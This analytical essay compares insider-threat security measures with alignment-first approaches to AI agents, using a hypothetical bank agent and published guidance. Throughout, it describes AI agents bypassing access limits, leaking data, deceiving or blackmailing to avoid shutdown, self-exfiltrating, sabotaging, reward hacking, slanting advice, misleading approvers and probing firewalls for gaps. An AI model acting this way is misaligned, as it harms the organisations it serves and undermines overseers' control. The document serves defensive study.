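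A bank that grants too little access will receive a stream of requests for more, and whoever handles them will be tempted to grant broad access once and not revisit it. The purchasing agent in the joint guidance got its excessive permissions this way, because the organisation wanted to reduce friction and evaluated the permissions only at the start. The agencies recommend granting extra rights for a particular sub-task and revoking them as soon as it is finished. This takes more work, but software can automate most of it.

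Finally, the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. With that approval step, the 02:14 transfer would have waited until morning, when a reviewer would have seen that it was sending a customer file to an unfamiliar address. That should stop the transfer whether it came from a thief, an injection or a mistake, as long as the network enforces the approval. If the agent's own software enforced it, a thief with the token could bypass it.

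Approval is less dependable when the agent writes the explanation that the reviewer reads. An agent trying to reach a journalist could describe the journalist's address as a partner's test server. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from the open-source security community OWASP, describes confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) places "decision-fatigue attacks" under the same OWASP entry. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless transfers may not look closely at the next one. The bank could reduce the problem by showing reviewers the file and destination that the network recorded, and by asking for approval rarely enough that people still read the requests. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should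 decide which actions need approval.

### What the joint guidance means by misalignment

The six agencies released their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), and they divide the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from excessive access and from stolen or imitated identities.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as a system that checks permissions when it starts and never again.
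- Behaviour risks are the ways in which agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise because people may be unable to trace which component or decision caused an action.

The agencies cover misalignment under behaviour risks, in a passage on "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". They write that agents may pursue their objectives in ways developers did not anticipate. Their main example is specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves a goal but defeats its purpose. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also mention agents that go to unsafe extremes when nobody has enforced clear boundaries, and agents that misread ambiguous instructions.

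In all of these examples, a person gave the agent its goal, and the problem is how the person stated it or how the agent pursued it. Pistillo and colleagues' definition instead concerns the model's own goals. The two meanings overlap because training can turn a badly stated objective into a lasting goal, but the agencies do not need to attribute such a goal to the agent.

In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave a real example of the goal misalignment risk described in its earlier guidance. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant made changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The assistant did what its user asked, but by means the user had not explicitly approved.

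A separate passage on deceptive behaviour comes closer to describing an agent with aims of its own. The agencies write that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities and intentions, and that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. But they link deceptive behaviour to how designers optimise agents for test performance, and they do not explain where a hidden intention would come from. An agent might resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its assigned task once it is switched off.

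Elsewhere, the agencies use similar language for agents that someone else controls. They use "rogue agents" to mean compromised ones, and they compare an agent to an insider threat when describing an attacker who exploits the agent's legitimate access. Even the scenario that introduces behaviour risks starts with a malicious employee, who asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up" the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

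The guidance thus mostly describes agents that pursue a badly stated task or serve an attacker. The bank's agent that used an administrator's password to speed up its tests fits the passage on goal misalignment almost perfectly. That passage is a poor match for the agent that sent customer records to a journalist, because it is hard to read "test this export function" as an instruction to do that. This case could perhaps fall under the passage on behaviour that even a system's creators did not foresee.

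This gap makes little difference to the agencies' advice, which is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks because they regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. But they concede that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work well for autonomous agents.

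### Rogue agents in OWASP's list

OWASP published its list in December 2025, drawing on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Most of the ten entries describe something an attacker can exploit, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identities and privileges, compromised components, poisoned memory and forged messages between agents. In its press release, OWASP (2025) presented the first three as examples of how attackers can subvert agents or the infrastructure around them.

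The tenth entry, on rogue agents, is broader. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cite an incident at the coding platform Replit as an example. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the entry as covering "compromised or misaligned agents". *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which classifies recorded failures with OWASP's codes, uses this code when an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, even if an adversary is operating it. A bank that uses the joint guidance's definition of "rogue" will therefore look for compromised agents, while one that follows the registry will also count agents that nobody compromised.

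PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's glossary page, classifies an agent as rogue based on how it acts, even if prompt injection or tampering set off the change in its behavior. On this reading, the OWASP entry would cover the bank's agent whether it leaked the file because of planted text or on its own initiative.

The registry also offers some indirect support for controls that do not depend on a single explanation of why an agent misbehaves. Of its 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list, 350 carry more than one code. The codes describe mechanisms and do not measure how often agents fail, but a bank that prepared for one mechanism at a time would be unprepared for most of these incidents.

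### Agents that search for gaps

A limit that works well against mistakes may fail against a capable agent that searches for a way round it. Suppose the bank's firewall blocks 999 of 1,000 outside addresses, and somebody left the last one open by accident. If a confused agent sends a file to one wrong address, and every address is equally likely, the chance that the file gets out is one in 1,000. An agent that tries each address in turn is certain to find the open one within 1,000 attempts, which might take a few seconds. The bank's one-in-1,000 estimate therefore applies only to the confused agent.

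Even very tight restrictions on the coding agent's account would have failed at the bank, because the agent stopped using that account and used the administrator's password instead. The agencies recognise that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and the directorate's August notice warns online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". The US agencies' October 2026 practices are based on a similar expectation.

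Supporters of the cause-neutral view can reply that if the same controls must work against every cause, they should be strong enough for the most demanding one. The bank already has to plan for a thief who tries every address, so its limits need not be based on mistakes alone. Much of the joint guidance already calls for controls this strong. The agencies want organisations to test regularly whether agents can get past communication barriers, monitors and human approval, to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and to deny them write access to the logs. They also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so the agent that tries 1,000 addresses might lose its network connection after the tenth.

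This reply is convincing for gaps that the bank can find and close, but the stricter controls limit how the bank can use the agent. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and maintaining a bank's payment software is neither. A bank that followed this advice strictly would not have bought the agent for this job. A bank that uses the agent anyway has to relax some of the advice, probably starting with whatever slows the agent down most.

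Strict limits also do little to prevent harm that an agent can do with the access its task requires. Snyk's *Rogue agents* illustrates this with a fictional agent that indexes an organisation's documents. A misleading memo leads the agent to treat popularity as a sign of relevance. Security advisories then disappear from search results because few people open them, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. The agent never exceeds its permissions. Similarly, the bank's coding agent must be able to change the payment software, so least privilege cannot stop it from making harmful changes. A human reviewer might notice a harmful change, but only if its effect is visible in the code.

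To decide how strong the controls must be, the bank also needs to estimate how good the model is at finding gaps. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, so an agent that doesn't try to get round a monitor in a test may still be able to do so later. Making this estimate effectively adds the model to the bank's threat model, even if the bank takes no position on what goals the model might have.

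## The case for treating the model as an insider

Supporters of the insider view would add the model to the threat model openly. Organisations already have a category for someone who does harm through a valid account, and a model with an account seems to fit it. Pistillo and colleagues make a detailed case for this in their memo, which they address to the US government. Their argument has four steps:

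1. An insider risk arises when someone or something has authorised access to valuable resources and can do damage with it, intentionally or not.
2. Organisations give AI models this kind of access.
3. Models can take damaging actions that nobody directed.
4. These models are therefore insider risks, and organisations should manage them much as they manage trusted staff.

The US definitions include unwitting harm, so the bank could accept this argument without believing that its coding agent has intentions.

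The definition is too broad. A backup program with access to the bank's files that deletes the wrong folder also meets it, and no bank runs an insider programme for backup software. Pistillo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to high-stakes uses and by stressing that models can act autonomously and against their organisation's wishes.

Graves (2026), who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a US military college, sets a more exact limit in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an article for the national security site Lawfare. She thinks a system is a matter for counterintelligence, the work of finding spies and traitors, when it has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and its inner workings are hard to inspect. The backup program doesn't qualify because it has access but no discretion.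 Graves also excludes several kinds of AI failure, including invented answers, which she considers an accuracy problem, and an outsider reaching the model through a software flaw, which she considers a cybersecurity problem.

Graves's limit would probably exclude cases where the bank's agent mistakes one address for another, whereas Pistillo and colleagues include mistakes. But she also worries that a model may mislead the people who rely on it by choosing or summarising evidence badly, and that is hard to separate from an accuracy problem.

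### Models on US defence networks

Most of the evidence that models have privileged access comes from the US Department of War, as the defence department is now called. The department assigns "impact levels" to its computing environments according to how sensitive their data is. Pistillo and colleagues report that it has put AI models on classified networks at levels 6 and 7. Agents that staff build through GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, can work at level 5 with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The platform has had more than 1.3 million users. Staff had created about 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to news reports cited in the memo.

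Some models have more specialised roles. The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to search for exploitable vulnerabilities, and AI systems reportedly help identify and rank targets in live military operations. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such work also gives a model a "special understanding" of an organisation's weaknesses, which US guidance counts as a form of insider access. An employee keeps that knowledge for years, but a model's weights do not change as it works, so it retains what it learns only if the software around it stores it, as the long-term memory of some agents does.

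This evidence shows that models are present on sensitive networks, but it shows less about what each can do there. A model that only summarises classified documents may have no way to send them anywhere. The number of GenAI.mil users does not measure any model's privileges. The agents at level 5 are better evidence because they can act on the data as well as read it.

Graves worries more about access to an institution's judgment. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI "co-workers" that help analysts draft key judgments. Graves compares this role to that of Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to head the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Philby passed on secrets, but he also worked where British and American officials formed their picture of the Soviet Union.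 A model that helps write intelligence reports could distort them by omitting a source or ranking it too low. A filter on outgoing files would not detect this, because no file would leave the agency.

### Leaks, sabotage and theft

To support the claim that models can do damage without anyone directing them to, Pistillo and colleagues match behaviours that researchers have observed to types of harm that US agencies already use to classify the acts of human insiders.

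| Model behaviour | Possible classification under insider rules |
|---|---|
| Covert whistleblowing | Unauthorised disclosure, specifically a leak |
| Blackmail of the developer or deployer | Unauthorised disclosure, specifically a leak |
| Sabotage of a task or system | Virtual sabotage, or an intentional or unintentional cyber threat |
| Self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control) and self-replication | Unauthorised disclosure, cyber threat, or theft of government or contractor property |
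| Mistakes | Accidental disclosure, known as a spill, or improper safeguarding |

They treat covert access to restricted tools, lying and attempts to disable oversight separately, because these behaviors do not fit a category of harm but could worsen harms in any category. They compare this concealment to how human insiders hide their actions, such as Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow for more than two decades.

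The matches are tentative, since Pistillo and colleagues write only that each behaviour "could potentially" count, and only if it happened in real use and involved classified or sensitive information. Sabotage fits best, because CISA's definition of virtual sabotage includes deleting code to prevent regular operations, which an agent with the right permissions can do as an employee can. Theft fits if the weights belong to the government or one of its contractors. Blackmail fits poorly, because US guidance defines a leak as a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media, and threatening to reveal information does not disclose it.

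The word "deliberate" in that definition also makes intent relevant again. Some categories of insider risk separate deliberate acts from accidents. If the bank's agent sends the customer file to a journalist on its own initiative, the closest category is a leak. If it sends the file to the wrong address by mistake, the closest is a spill. The log entry is the same in both cases. An organisation can therefore prepare for both events without deciding what a model intended, but it may have to decide afterwards to classify the incident.

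### Rules about "a person"

Pistillo and colleagues find that most US insider rules refer to people. Section 951 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2017 and the defence department's instruction on its insider threat programme both refer to "a person". The federal manual for contractors that handle classified information defines insiders as "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues conclude that programmes built on these rules may not naturally cover models. They add that this gap may make models a greater risk than staff, because agencies already run programmes to detect and stop human insiders.

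That comparison leaves out other safeguards. A model outside the insider programme may still be subject to access controls, network monitoring and the other measures that agencies recommend for AI agents. How much risk remains depends on what those measures cover.

Martin and Mercer would replace "person" with "entity", and their idea of an insider also differs from the memo's. Pistillo and colleagues start from access, whereas Martin and Mercer start from trust, defining insider risk as the security risk that arises from trusting people or AI systems. The bank would list what its agent can open and change under the access approach, and would also ask what reason it has to rely on the agent under the trust approach. Martin and Mercer suggest judging an AI system's trustworthiness by four qualities used for people: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They find that benign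 intentions are harder to apply to AI, because training and instructions shape a model's outputs, but that the other three transfer reasonably well.

Changing the wording would not be enough, because many of the procedures also assume a person. Employers check an applicant's identity, work history and criminal record, and sometimes look for large debts. Martin and Mercer accept that none of these checks applies directly to a model, so they propose substitutes. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a sort of CV. Nobody keeps criminal records for AI systems, but a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could one day record their wrongdoing. The measures that employers use after granting access need much less adaptation. Access controls, automated monitoring, reporting channels and investigations appear under nearly the same names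 in Martin and Mercer's lists for humans and for AI.

### A threat with no attacker

Security researchers' own classifications have a similar gap. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and observes that lists organised by type of attack misclassify threats that have no external adversary. Chu uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an alignment failure in which an agent acts against human intentions because it learned the wrong goal in training. Chu compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The employee seems loyal, passes security checks and does valuable work, and the problem appears only in unusual circumstances.

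The insider comparison fits misalignment better than the usual picture of a spy does. The agent in the joint guidance that disables security updates to maximise uptime would be an example if it learned in training to value uptime more than its operator does, since nobody recruited it and it has no grievance.

Even so, Chu does not quite make the model a threat actor. The survey's list of actors whose misconduct a design should withstand includes developers, operators, users, suppliers and other agents, along with the agent's environment, but not the agent itself. The entry on the insider threat gives the adversary's position as "None (emergent from training)". Chu also puts dormant backdoors in this category, although elsewhere the survey attributes them to someone who tampers with a model during training. Such backdoors have an adversary, so they fit the category badly.

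Chu also claims that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because by definition the agent behaves correctly in tests. This is true of any model that passes every test, but a definition can't show how many misaligned models would pass. A tester might catch an agent that values uptime too highly by giving it an update that needs a restart. Chu's conclusion that organisations should monitor agents continuously after deployment doesn't depend on the claim about tests. Few seem to do this. In a study Chu cites, fewer than 20% of surveyed enterprise deployments had any monitoring of behaviour across sessions.

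### Testing, monitoring and control

Pistillo and colleagues would use both testing and monitoring. They make three recommendations for models in high-stakes government work:

- Agencies should test each model adversarially in conditions that resemble its actual job, to find out whether it can misuse its access and whether it tends to. For the bank's agent, this might mean a copy of the bank's network with an administrator's password left in a file.
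- They should monitor models continuously once they are at work, report attempts at misaligned actions and block them promptly.
- They should adopt control measures, and strengthen them over time, to prevent harm from models that get past both the tests and the monitoring.

They also want agencies to specify which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and to have procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and holding a formal review. An agency would then keep checking the model's reliability after buying it.

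Graves makes a similar comparison with cleared officers, whom agencies periodically reinvestigate because people and threats change. She imagines a counterintelligence officer for AI who works inside the agency, independently of the vendor. This officer would check what data each agent had opened, which reports it had helped write, and whether it acted differently when the stakes were high.

Graves also considers what happens after a trusted model turns out to be unreliable. A company can repair the model, but it cannot withdraw an intelligence report that officials have already used. The agency would have to find and reopen the judgments that the model influenced, as it would after discovering a spy among its analysts. Security teams ordinarily investigate which systems an intruder reached, but here they would also have to investigate what people came to believe. The bank would have to do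 something similar if its agent had spent six months summarising security reviews for managers.

### How alike model and human insiders are

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their argument is most convincing about damage. If a document leaves a classified network, the agency loses the same secret whether an analyst or an AI agent sent it.

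The claim is weaker when applied to finding the insider. Investigators looking for human spies often start with signs of a motive. Graves recounts how Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Investigators eventually caught him through his finances, reports from sources and a multi-agency inquiry. A model has no finances to examine, and Graves accepts that models do not betray their users for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. An agency investigating a model therefore has to rely on other evidence.

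Some of that evidence is better than anything investigators have about people. Graves notes that researchers can study a model's training data, probe its weights and partly translate its internal activity into ordinary language. They can also pause it, copy it and question the copies. Martin and Mercer estimate that, with enough resources, a team might evaluate a language model in a day, while a reliable assessment of a person takes much longer. Graves concludes that institutions able to inspect a model will find it hard to defend choosing not to.

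Models are also harder to watch than employees in some respects. Martin and Mercer expect an AI insider to work faster than a person and to analyse far more information, and they suspect that its training data includes every publicly known insider case. It might also gain access by persuasion, for example by telling a systems manager that it can't finish its task without more permissions. Employees do this too, but a model could do it at any hour and across many more accounts.

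A hundred thousand AI agents may run on a handful of models. If one of those models has a tendency to misuse access, every agent built on it may share that tendency. Revoking one agent's account would leave the others running, so an agency might have to suspend all of them at once. It would be unlikely to suspend its whole staff after arresting one spy, because employees have different histories and motives, so one being a spy does not imply that others are.

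The consequences of misconduct also differ. An employee who considers stealing a file may fear prison. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary action, but they don't claim that it deters a model. They use deterrence for AI insiders to mean discouraging outsiders who might try to manipulate those systems. They also leave open who should be accountable when an AI system does harm.

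Some employees turn against an organisation shortly before leaving it, but Martin and Mercer, writing in early 2025, thought an AI system was unlikely to become hostile merely because somebody planned to switch it off. Graves, however, describes a staged experiment from June 2025 in which a model from the AI developer Anthropic threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. According to Graves, Anthropic's explanation is that the model had absorbed stories about machines that resist being turned off. That cause is very different from an employee's resentment, but an organisation would still have to plan for the threat.

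Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models themselves "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". Their own recommendations use the differences between models and people. An agency can test a copy of a model with hundreds of staged temptations before giving it any access, which it could not do with an analyst. The insider category is useful for deciding what to protect and estimating how bad a loss might be, but it is less useful for working out how investigators would find the cause of a loss or what they should do next.

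### Planning for the worst case

The comparison between AI and security threats is older than the recent work on insiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, developed it in his writing on the "security mindset", the habit of thinking about how a system can fail. One example is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US alignment organisation. Its security professional divides the mindset into an easier part and a harder one. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is the ability to imagine adversaries, which many programmers have. By this standard, listing the model as a possible threat actor takes only ordinary paranoia. The professional warns that people with only this part of the mindset overestimate their own safety.

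The Arbital entry *AI safety mindset* explains the parallel more directly. Security engineers defend against intelligent adversaries who search for any flaw, while AI safety researchers deal with systems that may become smarter than their designers and find unforeseen ways to pursue a goal. The LessWrong post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* contrasts building AI to be useful with building it to be secure. It credits many of the ideas behind this contrast to Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who wrote the essay *Security and AI alignment*.

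Not all of these writers wanted to defend organisations against hostile models. In a passage that appears in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Yudkowsky recommends "niceness as the first line of defense" and advises against relying on defeating a superintelligent adversary. One participant there summarises his approach as never building powerful adversarial systems. Treating the model as an insider also means expecting the worst, but from models that organisations have already decided to use.

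Others have since adopted the same assumption. Some researchers design safeguards meant to hold even against an uncooperative model. *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the framework Google DeepMind announced in June 2026 applies that phrase to untrusted autonomous agents.

The main advantage of treating the model as an insider is that an organisation can act without proof of intent. Banks commonly require two employees to approve a large payment, and nobody takes this as an accusation. Similarly, a bank can limit its coding agent without deciding whether the agent has goals or merely imitates text about people who do.

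The cause-neutral view has this advantage too, but the insider view is more specific about how strong the limits should be. A planner who imagines an insider has to assume that the agent knows the network, looks for any gap in the firewall and hides its attempts to get through. The planner would also ask what harm the agent could do within its permissions, as a trusted employee could.

Worst-case planning, however, does not account for how likely the worst case is, so a bank could spend heavily on protection against conduct its agent would never attempt. Pistillo and colleagues reduce this problem by applying their proposal only where a failure could damage national security. For an agent that books meeting rooms, the insider view may justify little more than a short list of permissions.

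### Borrowing an existing programme

The other advantage is administrative. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to adapt measures it already applies to people, including common guidelines for judging who may see classified information, continuous vetting, and monitoring of user activity on all classified networks. They do not discuss budgets, but an agency with an insider threat office already has investigators, funding and a way for staff to report concerns. If the rules covered entities as well as people, an employee who noticed an agent opening unrelated files would know whom to tell, and the office would have a duty to look into it.

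The existing staff would still need help. Graves thinks an AI counterintelligence officer would need a security clearance, a counterintelligence background, and enough technical knowledge to understand the people who audit models. An investigator who has spent twenty years on interviews and financial records may not have that knowledge. Martin and Mercer want personnel security specialists and AI experts to work together on the problem.

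Borrowing from personnel security may also leave too much work to the organisation that uses the model. Employers manage their staff alone, but a model has a provider that can share responsibility for its behaviour, since the provider chose its training data and can examine its weights. Graves acknowledges that AI companies have the technical visibility that agencies need, while agencies have the classified information and legal powers that companies lack. At the bank, an insider programme could revoke the agent's access within minutes, but only the provider could retrain the model.

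Martin and Mercer, who support applying personnel security to AI, call the discipline immature compared with cybersecurity and say that many of its practices have little empirical support. Specialists still struggle to identify reliable early signs that a person will become a harmful insider, and they know even less about what to look for in a model. An agency that extended its personnel security programme to AI would gain staff and procedures quickly, but it could not assume that the procedures work on models just because it has used them on people for decades.

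## What security measures leave unsolved about misalignment

An insider-threat programme can limit the damage a misaligned model does, but the model stays misaligned. If a bank revokes its coding agent's access after a suspicious transfer, the provider's other customers still run the same model with the same tendencies. People who prioritise alignment therefore want requirements on how developers train models and check what those models have learned to pursue. They don't object to firewalls or short-lived tokens, but they worry that a law addressing misalignment only through security will restrict what models can access and leave training unregulated.

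### Which discipline misalignment belongs to

Researchers who separate AI safety from AI security tend to put misalignment under safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, sort risks by intent and list "misaligned objectives" with software bugs under safety. Their examples of adversaries include malicious insiders but not the AI system itself. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, instead define safety as protecting the outside world from the system and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders, and they put "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety.

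Under either definition, the bank had a safety failure when its agent used an administrator's password to copy source code, even though each step looked like a break-in.

The classification matters because the two disciplines use different tools. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a checksum, which is a short number computed from a message, reveals accidental changes to the message, but detecting an attacker's changes requires an authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

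Neither tool would help much against a misaligned agent. Suppose the bank gives its agent a key to sign its reports. The authentication code proves that someone with the key produced the report and that nobody has changed it since. A misleading report from the agent would still have a valid code. Supporters of an alignment-first approach would say that the bank needs evidence about the agent, which cryptography cannot provide.

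A security engineer could reply that a firewall works equally well whichever field it is assigned to. Lin and colleagues also describe a lot of overlap. For example, a model that is too trusting because of an alignment problem is easier to hijack through prompt injection, so better alignment can improve security.

Still, the choice of category can affect what developers think about. Qi and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which already required medical device makers to manage safety risks but had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress passed legislation on the subject in 2022. An alignment-first supporter can argue that if safety rules did not get manufacturers to think about attackers, security rules may not get AI developers to think about what training teaches a model. This is only one example from another industry, but it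 is a good reason to state both security and alignment requirements explicitly.

### Slanted advice

Security controls check actions against a policy, such as a rule about which accounts may open which files. They can therefore miss harm that an agent does within its permissions.

Suppose the bank asks its agent to compare three fraud-detection products, one of which uses a model from the agent's own developer. The agent reads only the documents it has permission to read and recommends the product that uses its developer's model. Every fact in its report is true, but the report has two pages on the competitors' drawbacks and one line on those of the one it recommends. The bank may spend millions on the wrong product without any file leaving the bank or any alarm sounding.

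Organisations have the same problem with human consultants. They handle it by asking about conflicts of interest and getting a second opinion, and don't expect the security department to solve it. With a model, the bank can go further by swapping the product names in the documents and running the comparison a hundred times. If the model keeps recommending the same name after the swap, it is biased towards that name.

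This reply works when the bank already suspects a particular slant. It works less well if the agent's advice is subtly slanted in a way the bank hasn't thought of, such as towards making the bank more dependent on AI agents. To measure a slant, the bank would also need some idea of what unbiased advice looks like. It would then be evaluating the model's alignment, even if its security team did the work.

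### Whose intentions count

Security measures also take the operator's policy as given. Suppose a bank forbids anyone to send customer records outside the company, and an agent sends some to a journalist as evidence of fraud. Security staff can establish that the agent broke the rule, but not whether a well-designed agent would have kept quiet, told the bank's auditors or refused to continue.

The problem is more serious when the operator is in the wrong. Suppose managers tell the agent to write letters that hide overdraft fees from customers, in breach of consumer law. If the agent does so from its own account and accesses nothing else, a security audit would find nothing wrong with its conduct.

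Pistillo and colleagues define misalignment as a departure from what a model's developers or deployers intended, but this definition works only when developers and deployers agree. Here the provider may have intended the agent to refuse unlawful requests, while the bank intended it to obey. Qi and colleagues' account of alignment calls for AI systems to reject inappropriate instructions and also to pursue the objectives people really intend, but in the case of the letters about fees, the agent has to choose between the two.

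The alignment-first view is right that security rules leave open whom a model should be aligned with. A defender of those rules can fairly answer that security isn't meant to settle this. A bank's guards don't set its policy on fees, nor should customers want them to, and courts and regulators decide what the bank may write to its customers. But a law that requires models to be "aligned" doesn't settle the question either unless it specifies with whom. In practice, developers often decide. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists breaches of the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, among the failures it tests for. A vague alignment law could therefore leave the decision to the company that sells the model.

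### Blame and intent

A developer might use the threat-actor label to escape blame for harm its model causes. Qi and colleagues explain that under US law, a court could hold a company liable if it released a model without any guardrails and the model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed the guardrails, a court might decide that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. If a model is officially classed as a threat actor, its developer might similarly argue that the model's own actions broke that link.

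Calling the model an intruder would be an awkward defence for the company that built it, and prosecutors do not seem inclined to accept it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The lawsuit shows that officials can describe models as out of control and still hold the developer responsible, though it is only an allegation and does not show how courts will treat the question. Similarly, banks usually have to compensate customers when a clerk steals from them, even though the clerk was an insider threat.

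Calling a model an "actor" may also imply intentions it lacks. This could lead a security team to look for a hidden plan when the model had only copied bad habits from old code.

*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by alignment researcher Quintin Pope, disputes Yudkowsky's worry that a system trained to predict human preferences will look for ways to make its predictions easier. Pope argues that a system that makes predictions doesn't necessarily want to predict well in the long term, just as people see all day without making good vision one of their long-term priorities.

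Pope may be right about wants, but someone planning security can often leave the question open. An agent can find the gap in the bank's firewall without malice, or even a lasting goal, by trying every outside address until one works. Planning for the worst case is therefore reasonable when designing controls, although it may mislead an investigator looking for a cause.

### Pope's objection to the security analogy

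Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that alignment research needs the security mindset. Pope thinks that most fields, including machine learning, are unlike computer security, and that people manage most important things, such as raising children, without a security mindset.

Pope objects to an analogy about training, not to passwords or firewalls. He argues that the mathematical principles that determine what a model learns are not an opponent and do not look for ways round a researcher's defences. He accepts that a model that came out of training misaligned would be an opponent, and that security thinking would then make sense.

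This fits the alignment-first view well, because it suggests that developers should focus on training a model that nobody has to defend against. Yudkowsky's side would partly agree, since the Arbital entry on the safety mindset also describes the task as configuring a very capable AI so that it doesn't become adversarial. The two sides disagree largely about how difficult this is and which habits of thought help.

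However, training can expose a developer's mistakes much as an attack would. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. If the grader has a loophole, training rewards any behaviour that exploits it. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking. The grader's author therefore has to look for loopholes as carefully as if someone were attacking it.

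Pope believes that researchers have made enormous progress on this problem. OpenAI was less confident in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), where it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research and so relied heavily on security to restrict what its models could access.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the two therefore propose limits on how far such systems may exceed human capabilities. Their argument concerns systems much more capable than the bank's agent, but it counts against any alignment-first view that treats other safeguards as unnecessary once a system is aligned.

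### Vetting

Each measure in an insider programme depends on something about people that a model may not share.

Vetting depends on a person's past. A bank assumes that someone who has handled money honestly for ten years will probably keep doing so, and the applicant lived most of those years without knowing the bank would ask about them. A model has no such history, so the bank has to rely on tests. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

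Unlike references, tests can provide a large number of trials. Suppose a tester gives the bank's agent *n* realistic opportunities to misuse its access, and it takes none of them. If the agent misused its access in a proportion *p* of such cases, the chance of seeing *n* clean results would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of misuse in such cases is below about 0.1%.

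At a misuse rate of one in 1,000, an agent with 10,000 opportunities a month to misuse its access could do so about ten times a month. The calculation holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the real job. If the agent can tell the tests from the job, 3,000 clean tests may be weak evidence of what it will do at work.

Unlike an employee, a model can also be replaced overnight by a different one under the same name, so earlier vetting may no longer apply. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions and was more likely to go ahead without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems on the reasons in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A bank that had carefully vetted the previous version could not have assumed that the new one was as trustworthy.

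### Separation of duties and shared flaws

Banks divide sensitive tasks so that nobody can complete them alone. For example, one employee requests a large payment and two others approve it. This safeguard depends on people being different enough that both approvers are unlikely to be dishonest at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that each approver has a 0.1% chance of being untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy approver lets any harmful request through. The chance that two independent people are both untrustworthy is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

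Suppose the bank replaces its two approvers with two copies of one model, and there is a 0.1% chance that training left a flaw that makes the model untrustworthy. Both copies would share the flaw, so the chance that both fail is still 0.1%, the same as with a single approver.

| Illustrative case, with a 0.1% chance for each approver | Independent people | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two approvers are untrustworthy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
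| At least one of 1,000 is untrustworthy | About 63% | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 are untrustworthy | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Average number untrustworthy among 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

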